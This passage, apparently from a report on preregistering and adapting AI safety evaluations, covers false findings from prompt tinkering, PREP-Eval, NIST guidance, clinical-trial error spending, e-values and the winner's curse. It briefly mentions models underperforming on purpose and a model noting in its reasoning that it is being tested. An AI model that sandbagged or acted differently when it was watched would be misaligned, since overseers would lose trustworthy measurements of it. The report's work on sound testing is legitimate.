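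To test the protocol, the team needed tasks where any positive finding would be false. In the first task, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. The team counted a manipulation as successful if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had received any treatment between the two days, so the models should have picked the second day about half the time. The team counted a manipulation as successful if the model picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

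The team ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 11 configurations. These differed in the wording of the prompt, the use of examples, the randomness of the answers and whether the model received one item or ten at a time. Some prompts were slanted, such as one that presented the second day as a follow-up on which people might have switched to healthier food. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding, the team checked whether the same configuration did so again on the next model that gave usable answers.

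| Test | False findings on one model | Failed to carry over to the next | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

The team registered its test plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the last model before registration, only one did so on Grok. These seven cases are also counted in the two larger totals, so they confirm that the team followed its plan more than they add new evidence. The totals are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries.

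Of the 184 usable results on the food diaries, 24% reached the 53% mark. Configurations that had reached it on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, so an earlier success made almost no difference. Many of the successes were probably luck, because a model that tossed a coin for each pair would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level a standard significance test would require.

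The peer reviews show more real manipulation. Only 12% of all peer-review results reached the 3% mark, but 26% of configurations that had succeeded on one model also succeeded on the next. Four of the six that succeeded on both models were prompts that presented ten reviews at once.

The protocol still holds up, since reporting lucky results is a large part of p-hacking. But if luck was the main problem, running the registered analysis on new diaries with the same model might have given much of the same protection. The study did not compare this approach with the protocol.

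The protocol worked fairly well even when the team assumed a more cunning researcher. If the researcher registered the configuration that scored highest on the current model, or the one that had succeeded on the most models so far, at least 60% of the manipulations still failed. If only one company's models were eligible, at least half failed, though some of these samples were very small.

The team also checked that the protocol doesn't hide real effects. It resampled the diaries so that the second day had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. Runs on the next model detected these effects about as often as repeat runs on the same model did. The delay was also short. On a random day during the study, a researcher would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next eligible model.

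A dishonest researcher could register many configurations privately and report only the one that worked. If each had an independent 27% chance of carrying over, five registrations would give about an 80% chance of at least one false finding. Thomas and colleagues point out that the popular registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF, another popular registry, makes plans public after a set period.

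They also explain why waiting for a newer model without registering anything isn't enough. Four of the six models released after their registration still produced a false finding in at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search through the configurations would have found it.

### When the model is the subject of the test

Thomas and colleagues rely on models changing. A trick that works on one model often fails on the next, while the true answer stays the same whichever model reads the diaries. A safety test measures the model itself, so a change of model can make the test questions uninformative.

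If the testers had registered the earlier suite of 40 medium-difficulty items a year before a much stronger model arrived, the date would prove that nobody had picked easy items to make that model look good. The items would still be too easy to measure how strong the model is.

Thomas and colleagues have in mind researchers who can't use a model until its developer releases it. But a developer can run its own model months earlier, and usually tests many snapshots during training, so if it registers a plan the day before the launch, it may already know the result. To get the same protection as an outside researcher, it would have to register the plan before anyone runs the items on any version of the model, ideally before training starts.

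The conflict between commitment and flexibility is worse for developers than for outside evaluators. An evaluator who gets access to a model two weeks before its launch can register up-to-date test items the day before access begins. If a developer registers before training, the items have many more months to become outdated. This is a good reason to let outside evaluators choose some items, even if the developer's staff are just as skilled and honest.

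Safety testers can use the protocol more directly for the model that grades the replies. If a team has tuned its grading instructions on current models, it could register those instructions and use the next eligible model as the grader. If the team had tuned the instructions to produce favourable grades, perhaps without noticing, that tuning would often not work on the new grader. The team would still need to regrade stored replies, as after any change of grader.

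### PREP-Eval and other templates

The most detailed protocol for registering AI evaluations comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. It has six phases:

1. Set the goals.
2. Design the evaluation.
3. Write the project plan and register it.
4. Collect the data.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions and complete the registration.

In the first phase, the team separates the purpose of the evaluation from its technical objectives. For example, a team might want to know whether a customer-service bot is safe to deploy, and decide to measure how often it reveals private data. If the team writes down both, readers can judge whether the measurement serves the purpose. In the second phase, the team specifies its estimator, the quantity it will report. For red-teaming, Carro and colleagues want this to be an estimate of risk based on the probability and impact of the problems found,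 not just a count of them.

The registration at the end of the third phase can be public or private. A company could show a sensitive plan only to a review board or a trusted outsider. In the last phase, the team adds a final report that lists and explains every departure from the plan.

Outside review of the plan also makes it harder to register a study that is already finished. If reviewers can demand even small changes, such as a different exclusion rule, a team that has secretly collected its data will struggle to comply.

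Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases, including a red-team study of GPT-3. Five are reconstructions of existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the forms can be filled in, but not that registration would have changed any result. The protocol also doesn't cover in detail how to turn results into a decision about deployment. A safety team would have to add that part, where a company has the most to gain from staying vague.

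Carro and colleagues say the protocol is a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. The limit on short deadlines is a problem for safety testing, because outside evaluators often get little time with a model, but they could still prepare most of the plan before they get access.

Vaccaro makes a similar case for experiments on how AI agents behave. These experiments are cheap to repeat and leave researchers many choices, which makes it easy to search for a preferred result. That search is harder with human experiments, which are expensive to repeat, and with ordinary benchmarks, which leave fewer choices.

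To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for the anchoring effect (unrelated to anchor items), the human tendency to make estimates too close to an initial number. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and the answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index of anchoring. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the initial number, to above one. A researcher could support either the conclusion that models think like people or the opposite by choosing which versions to report.

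Some of this variation must be real, since different models and questions can produce different effects, and small samples may explain some of the rest. The demonstration still shows that finding an effect in three different models is weak evidence if nobody knows how many models the researchers tried, though it doesn't show that any particular published finding is wrong.

Vaccaro's template requires the exact prompts, the version of every model (including the grader), and the rules for handling refusals and unusable replies. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. If they plan to check whether a finding holds across several models, they must name all of them in advance and report every result.

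### What the US government asks of evaluators

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices in which evaluators define their objectives and select benchmarks, then run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results.

Under the draft, evaluators should first document what they want to measure, according to Executive Gov, a trade publication. The draft also treats benchmarks as best suited to tasks that stay stable over time, which is a serious restriction for safety tests. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the settings to specify for AI agents include the software around the model, the stopping conditions and the budgets for tokens, time and money. According to the PRML appeal, the draft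 explicitly compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

The guide covers only automated benchmarks. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has a similar scope and focuses on evaluators who use existing tests. Teams therefore have less official guidance if they want to register a red-team exercise or items written for a model that doesn't exist yet.

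Few evaluators seem to preregister so far. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require it. The developer of PRML read 29 case studies from a Singapore program for testing AI products and could work out the pass/fail rule in only three. The developer also reports that *Evaluation Cards* found the preregistration field empty for practically all of 635 benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks may still have preregistered plans, because *Evaluation Cards* fills its fields mostly from published documents and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. The developer also has an interest in showing that preregistration is rare.

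### Objections to preregistration

Some economists doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can try a plan, see that it works and then register it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result. That is a good argument for having a safeguard, but it doesn't show that registration works as one. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose earlier trials and confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but both requirements depend on researchers being honest or afraid of being caught.

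The stronger reply is to make the trial run impossible. Outside researchers can register their test plan before they have access to the model. Registration alone can't stop a developer that already has the model from testing it privately first, but a custodian can keep the test items away from the developer.

Vaccaro disagrees with those who argue that publishing the code is enough, because rerunning it reproduces only the final version of the experiment and doesn't show which versions the researchers abandoned. Safety testers also often can't publish the test items or give outsiders the model.

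Plans can also be too vague to constrain anyone. Suppose a company registers a test of 200 dangerous tasks with a danger threshold of 50%, and writes only that it will "handle refusals appropriately". The model completes 90 tasks, fails 70 and refuses 40. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 45%, which is below the threshold, while excluding them gives 56%, which is above it. Registering the plan in advance doesn't help, because it allows both ways of scoring.

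Better plans can solve this. The test that Thomas and colleagues apply to eligible models works for every part of a plan. A stranger with the plan and the model's replies should be able to calculate the same score and reach the same decision. A company can check this by giving someone outside the team the plan and some replies from an old model. The plan is unfinished if that person has to ask, for example, how to count a refusal.

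Others worry that registration stifles exploration. Testers find many important failures by noticing something odd and following it up. Carro and colleagues and Vaccaro both reply that testers can explore as much as they like if they label the findings as exploratory. They may also depart from the plan if they explain why.

For safety tests, this reply is even stronger than they claim. If an unplanned experiment shows that a model will write working malware, the finding doesn't need a registered plan, because anyone with access can reproduce it. Registration matters most for reassuring results, because readers need to know that the testers didn't go looking for them. A company should never dismiss a demonstrated danger because the test wasn't registered.

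Registration takes time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said it made projects longer and more stressful but still recommended it overall. Carro and colleagues argue that the team would have to do much of this work later anyway, and that planning can reveal a problem, such as too few test items, before the team pays for the runs.

A preregistered test plan may be obsolete by the time the model arrives. Specifying exact items, a fingerprint and a clear threshold can prevent cherry-picking, but the result won't be informative if the model passes every item or attackers have switched to a method the suite doesn't cover.

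A public test plan may make the result look better than it is, because readers who see that a company followed its plan may not ask whether the test was still worth running. Harder items and a broader range of attacks make the test less likely to become outdated, but they have to be in the plan from the start. Otherwise the team must change a registered plan, and whether readers can trust the new result depends on who makes the change, when, and what they have already seen.

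## Changing the plan without choosing the result

Changing a test plan can give an unsafe model another chance to pass. Some changes add no such chance, and for some others, testers can calculate before the test starts how much the chance of passing increases.

### What free choice costs

If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one test suite, a company that runs ten independent suites and publishes only the best result has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of publishing a passing result. Real suites overlap, so the true figure would be between 5% and 40%.

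The company could run all ten suites honestly by making each one stricter, so that the chances of a false pass on each add up to at most 5%. Suppose "unsafe" means giving harmful help on at least 1% of requests, and a model must pass a suite without a single failure. One suite run alone needs 299 requests to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. If the company runs ten, each needs 528 requests to keep its chance below 0.5%. The company also has to declare in advance that it will run ten suites.

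Testers can also get extra chances at a favorable result from a single suite by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this would produce a false finding if investigators compared two equally effective treatments and tested for a difference at the 5% level each time they looked at the accumulating data.

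| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The chance rises more slowly than with separate suites because each look reuses the earlier data. Five independent tests would give 23%.

Pocock illustrated the correction with a lymphoma trial, treating it as if the investigators had planned five looks at the data. At the fifth look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large between equally good treatments, was about 0.04. This would have counted as a finding in a single planned test, but with five looks the threshold was 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

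The same thing happens in a safety test. Under the registered plan described earlier, a model passes if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 1%, which allows at most four failures in 1,000 requests. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 2.9% of the time. If the testers instead calculate the bound after every 200 requests and stop as soon as it falls below 1%, the same model passes 6.2% of the time.

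### Who makes the change and what they know

Testers can change a plan by following a rule they wrote beforehand, by asking someone who hasn't seen the results, or by deciding for themselves after seeing them.

Testers who write the rule before the test can also calculate its error rate in advance. They list every path the rule allows and add up the chances that an unsafe model gets cleared along each one. A clear, written rule can still have a high error rate. For example, the rate for "Run ten suites and publish the best" is up to 40%.

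A change made by someone who hasn't seen the results also preserves the error rate, in this case because the choice can't depend on the model's luck. If an outside panel replaces an outdated category of attacks without knowing how the model did on it, the new items are no more likely to favour the model than the old ones were. The 2019 guidance on adaptive trials from the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes a trial of a drug for head injuries that grew from 400 to 450 patients after an interim check of outcomes pooled across the drug and placebo groups. A safety team could similarly add items when it learns that its graders often disagree, as long as nobody tells it how the disputed replies were scored.

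The timing of the change must also be independent of the results. If a company asks the panel for a new suite each time the model fails the old one, the chance of a false pass is back to 40% after ten suites, even if the panel doesn't know the results. The panel should decide when to change the suite, or an outside event, such as the publication of a new attack, should trigger the change.

When testers change the plan after seeing the results, they usually can't calculate the error rate, because nobody knows what they would have done with different results. But they can always add a new test and require the model to pass both the old one and the new one, because this can't make an unsafe model more likely to pass. It can make a safe model more likely to fail. A safe model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

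### A registered branch, worked through

A registered branch is a rule that sends the model to a different test if a stated condition is met. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model needs its strictest safeguards against hacking. It decides that a model needs them if it could solve at least half of a bank of very hard tasks. It registers this procedure:

1. Give the model 100 ordinary hacking tasks.
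2. If it solves 90 or fewer, use the standard safeguards.
3. If it solves more than 90, open a sealed tier of 40 tasks drawn at random from the hard bank.
4. If it solves 14 or fewer of those, use the standard safeguards. If it solves 15 or more, use the strictest ones.

A model that can solve exactly half of the hard bank will solve 14 or fewer of 40 tasks about 4% of the time. If it can solve 97% of the ordinary tasks, it will score 90 or below, and so miss the branch, about 0.1% of the time. The total chance of wrongly clearing the model is therefore about 4.1%.

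The 97% figure is a guess about a model that doesn't exist yet. If the dangerous model solved only 90% of the ordinary tasks, it would not be given the hard tier more than half the time. Opening the hard tier for any score above 80 would cut that chance to about 0.2%, but the company would have to run it on more models. As with adaptive tests, giving every model a few hard tasks would also help catch one that underperforms on purpose.

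The last step counts only the answers to the hard tier, because some models reach that tier by luck. A model that can solve 88% of the ordinary tasks will score above 90 about 23% of the time, and when it does, its average score will be about 92. Its answers to the hard tasks are new, so that luck doesn't inflate them. Combining the tiers would also make the result harder to interpret. A model that solved 95 ordinary tasks and 20 hard ones would have an overall score of 82%, and that number would change if the company had included more ordinary tasks.

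If the company hasn't prepared a harder tier, the plan fails when it is most needed. Suppose the model solves 98 of the 100 ordinary tasks and saturates the suite. The testers now have to write hard tasks and choose a pass mark when they can already try the tasks on the model, and each of those choices could decide the verdict. They may also lack the time to do this well, because a hard tier can take months to build.

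A company can limit the damage by registering a default that gives the model the strictest safeguards if no prepared test can settle the question. The company then bears the consequences of its own lack of preparation. It will also need a new sealed tier for the next model, because its staff will have seen the old one and its training data may include it.

Branches can also cover unexpected outside events. For example, the plan could state that if someone publishes a new class of attack before the release, an outside panel will write 300 requests that use it, before seeing any of the model's replies. The model would then have to pass both these requests and the original suite.

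### Error spending in clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because patients can die if a trial continues after one treatment is clearly better. In an adaptive trial, they plan in advance how early results may change the rest of the trial. A method called error spending fixes how much of the allowed chance of a false finding each look at the data may use.

A safety team could use the same method on the 1,000-request test. It allows a 1% chance of wrongly passing the model at an early look after 460 requests, where the model passes only if it has had no failures. Otherwise the test continues, and the model passes at the end if it has had at most four failures in total. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes at one of these two points 3.5% of the time, which is still below 5%. A much safer model, with a failure rate of 0.1%, passes at the early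 look 63% of the time, which saves 540 requests.

Stopping early leaves less evidence about everything else. With ten kinds of harm in the suite, 460 clean replies give an upper bound of about 6% for each kind, compared with 3% after 1,000 clean replies.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used error spending. The investigators set p-value thresholds of 0.0125, 0.0161 and 0.0203 for interim analyses after 25%, 50% and 75% of the patients, and 0.0248 for the final analysis. At the first interim analysis, after 174 of 690 planned patients, the p-value was 0.004, and they stopped enrolment. The final analysis included all 221 patients who had joined by then and gave almost the same estimate of the benefit.

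Error spending lets investigators reschedule an interim analysis for practical reasons, such as slow recruitment, but not because of the results. The FDA gives the example of a team that brings the next analysis forward because the current result is close to the threshold. Doing this raises the chance of a false finding.

The FDA's guidance treats changes differently depending on where they come from:

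- For planned changes, it wants the rule, the timing and the statistical method in writing before the trial starts.
- For changes prompted by outside information, it accepts that they don't affect the validity of the statistics. But it warns that a company can hardly prove that outside information was the only reason unless it hasn't seen the comparative results.
- For unplanned changes prompted by the trial's own results, it strongly discourages companies from going ahead without meeting the agency first, unless patients' safety is at stake.

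*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a newer international draft published in the US by the FDA, covers only planned changes. It is less useful to AI testers facing a new attack or a surprising result, the cases they are most likely to encounter.

Both documents recommend having an independent committee look at the interim results, so that the company running the trial doesn't see them. The committee applies the plan, and the FDA doesn't want it looking for new things to change. Its decisions can still reveal results. If the plan ties the number of extra patients to the size of the effect so far, anyone who knows the rule and how many patients were added can work out the effect. The same would be true of a safety plan that called for more test items when a model was close to failing.

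Investigators have more freedom to stop a trial that is going badly. If the stopping rule is non-binding, they can choose whether to stop or continue, because stopping for poor results can't produce a false success. A safety team can likewise fail a model at any time without raising the chance that an unsafe one passes. If the plan makes the rule binding and lowers the pass mark in return, the team has to follow it. The FDA would probably treat a trial that continued in breach of a binding rule as a failure, whatever its final result.

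### Redesigning the second half of a test

Testers can sometimes make an unforeseen change after seeing results and still control the error rate, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains. After the first stage, part of the error allowance remains. The testers may redesign the second stage however they like if it uses new data and its chance of a false pass stays within that remainder. They must fix the rule for combining the stages before the first stage begins.

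Under one such rule, testers multiply the p-values from the two stages and clear the model if the product is at most 0.0087. Here a p-value is the chance that a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would do at least this well. Suppose a model answers 200 requests without a failure, which gives a p-value of 0.134. The second stage then needs a p-value of 0.065 or less, which takes 273 more answers without a failure. The testers can choose the size of the second stage after seeing the first, but they need 473 answers without a failure in total, when a single planned test would have needed 299.

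A safety team can also change the content of the second stage, but the combined result may then not mean what the team wants. If the first stage used simple English requests and the second used coded ones, a small product of the two stages' p-values shows only that the failure rate is below 1% on at least one of the two kinds. The E20 draft raises a similar concern about trials whose results differ before and after a change. A team that switches to new attacks should usually judge the model on the new answers alone.

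### Tests that can stop at any time

Planning when to look at interim results doesn't help a team that can't predict when it will have to stop. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which examines how well AI models read stock charts, notes that evaluators routinely end runs early because the money runs out or a provider withdraws a model. Anytime-valid inference can handle this because its error guarantees hold whenever the testers stop and however often they check the results.

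*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose testers start with $1 and bet against the hypothesis that a model fails at least 1% of requests. Each safe reply multiplies their money by 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. Each multiplier is the probability of that kind of reply at a failure rate of 0.1%, divided by its probability at a rate of 1%.

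On average, the bet breaks even if the true failure rate is 1% and loses money if the rate is higher. In either case, the testers have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. They can therefore clear the model as soon as they have $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false pass. The table compares this with tests whose size the testers fix in advance.

| Failures along the way | Requests needed, size fixed in advance | Requests needed, stopping at any time |
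|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 4 | 913 | 1,353 |

The flexible test needs 11% more requests for a model with a clean record and 48% more for one with four failures. In return, a team that runs out of money at $12 can publish that figure and continue next month from the same point. Brannath and Fischer say that most conventional adaptive designs end with a simple yes or no, although they prove that the two approaches are formally equivalent. Testers still have to choose the multipliers before each reply arrives, because otherwise they could pick the bet that would have won.

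The guarantee also requires the bet to account for any way earlier replies help predict later ones. If 25 requests share a template, the testers should treat them as a single bet. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* does this with related questions.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) applies the method to estimating a new model's score on a fixed question bank. It builds on the work of Wu and colleagues described earlier, in which a program uses past models' results to choose informative questions. Wu and colleagues' 95% intervals are valid only if the number of questions doesn't depend on the answers, whereas Hsu and Shekhar's are valid at every point in the run. Hsu and Shekhar also found that choosing questions at random sometimes narrowed the interval faster than using past results to choose them. When the predictions are wrong, or the program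 gives some questions a tiny chance of selection, it has to bet cautiously and the interval narrows more slowly. A capability jump would make wrong predictions more likely, so random selection is a reasonable choice when testers expect one.

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may retrain its model between tests. The old model's 460 clean replies are then weak evidence about the new one, so each retrained version needs its own test. Each test is another chance for an unsafe version to pass. If a company retrains after every failure and all ten of its versions are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is again about 40%.

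The company can adapt error spending to this by spreading the budget over versions instead of looks. It could allow the first version a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The total never exceeds 5%, however many versions the company makes. If a model must have a clean record to pass, the first version needs 368 clean replies, and each later version needs about 69 more than the one before. The guarantee holds even if the company uses past failures to guide its training, as long as each version is tested on a new random draw of items that the company hasn't seen.

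Drug trials also make it easier to keep people from seeing results. A hospital can give patients unlabelled pills without the company knowing who received the drug, but an AI developer always has access to its own model. And diseases rarely change in response to a trial, while attackers read published safety results and look for what the testers missed.

### The winner's curse

Choosing a winner by its score makes that score misleading, even if everyone is honest. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly because of luck, so the winner tends to do worse on new items. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

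*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search for a better way to use the same model. Such a system tries many prompts or small programs on test items and keeps the best. If it then reports the winner's score on those same items, the score is too high. A safety team would have this problem if it tried 20 cautious system prompts on a red-team suite and reported the best score.

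The team's correction, called SIREN, has four steps:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a separate pool of items and split it in half at random.
3. Use one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores, and use the other half to calculate the weighted average score.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in this study, and average the results.

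A further calculation gives error bars that include the uncertainty from choosing between candidates. The researchers tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 open models, four search budgets and two search methods: random search and DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each kind of report and a reference score. The middle column is for a method that also uses repeated splits, choosing the best candidate on one half of the items and scoring it on the other.

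| Questions and search method | Winner, scored on the same items | Winner, scored on other items | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The errors could change decisions. Across 176 comparisons of a tuned system with an untuned one, the winner's score on the same items correctly indicated whether the tuned system was better in 109 cases, while SIREN did so in 167.

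However, the reference score favours SIREN because it uses SIREN's own weighting of candidates. Those weights are nearly equal, since a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and a well-chosen winner really should beat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps mix errors with differences between reporting rules, and they also compare each method with its own target.

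The middle column helps separate the two because it uses different items to choose and to score, so its gap can't come from reusing items. Subtracting that gap from the first column's leaves 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows, a better estimate of the winner's curse in this study than the full 1 to 3 points. A team that will deploy only its best candidate would learn more from scoring that candidate on new items than from SIREN's near-average.

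Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size by repeatedly drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how much each subset overstated its winner's score. Across 14 benchmarks, the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, correcting for this lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points estimated to be luck.

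Xu and colleagues checked the correction by picking the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove this error, because it comes from chance, not leaked questions. A developer that tests 50 training snapshots on a secret safety suite and releases the best one should expect that snapshot's score to be somewhat too good.

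### Five designs compared

The table compares five ways to choose a suite. A motivated evaluator is one who wants a particular result and will use any freedom the design leaves to get it.

| Design | Capability jump | External shock | Motivated evaluator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen suite | Gives only a lower bound once the model passes nearly everything | Still describes the old threats | Can't change items, but may run several suites and publish one | Cheap to run, but may become useless |
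| Random draw from a bank | Estimates the score on the bank correctly, but the bank may be too easy | Misses a new attack unless the bank contains it | Has little freedom if a public seed makes the draw | Hundreds of items per model |
| Adaptive test | Reaches the hardest items quickly, then has nothing harder to offer | May rely on difficulties that no longer hold | Has little freedom during the run, more during calibration | Answers from many reference models |
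| Refreshed suite with anchors | Can add harder items, but loses the link to old scores if the jump is too large | Can add the new attack | Can choose which items to add and which anchors to drop, unless rules decide | Constant writing and retesting of old models |
| Registered branches | Opens a harder tier, if there is one | Starts a new test, if the plan foresaw the event | Has little freedom if the tiers are sealed and the total error is known | Items that may never be used, and more planning |

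Testers can combine these designs, for example by drawing each tier of a registered branch at random from a bank. Branches can handle more kinds of change than the other designs, but only changes that somebody anticipated. They also take more work to justify. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies have the same objection to the E20 draft, under which they would have to do more to defend an adaptive trial than an ordinary one. AI companies may respond to similar demands by registering a simple frozen suite, which is easier to approve but more likely to be out of date.

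### Strict commitment and expert discretion

Supporters of strict commitment can point out that outsiders cannot check why a company changed its plan. A good reason and a convenient one look the same in writing, and even an honest tester may not be able to tell them apart. With a fixed plan, readers know the error rate without having to trust anyone. If the plan turns out to be outdated, the company can report that the test was uninformative and keep its strictest safeguards until it has a better one. A company that expects to have to keep those safeguards if its plan fails will put more effort into the plan. If it knows it can amend the plan later, it has less reason to prepare a harder tier.

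No plan can anticipate everything that an expert would notice. Ciolino and colleagues argue that interim rules in medical trials should guide the monitoring board but generally not bind it, because the board has to consider the whole trial. In an example from the E20 draft, a plan picks the more effective of two doses. If both work about equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, following the plan could harm patients. Similarly, a safety team might find that a model passed every item but often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. A team that cleared the model because the plan didn't cover this would be reckless.

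The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the examples given in favor of discretion mostly involve someone noticing a danger. Experts who can only delay a release, add tests or demand more safeguards can't make an unsafe model more likely to pass. Discretion does the most damage when experts use it to clear a model that failed. A company could let its experts add precautions freely but require new test answers before anyone clears a failed model. This would hold back some safe models for no good reason, and experts with a grudge against the company could abuse their power to delay.

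Sometimes the registered result is wrong. Suppose the plan allows four failures in 1,000 requests and the model has seven. The testers then find that the grader marked three harmless replies as harmful. Correcting those leaves four failures, so the model passes. But the testers reread only the seven replies marked as harmful. If the grader also missed harmful content in 0.5% of the 993 replies it passed, there are about five more failures, and the true total is about nine, which is over the limit.

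The testers should report both the seven failures under the original plan and the four after the correction, along with the date of the change, the reason for it and what they had seen when they made it. They should also have people who don't know the original grades check a random sample of the passed replies. The two results lead to opposite decisions, so the fairness of the amendment matters much more than it would if they led to the same one. The company should therefore keep the original verdict, fix the grader and test the model on a new draw of items, counting that test as another attempt in its error budget.
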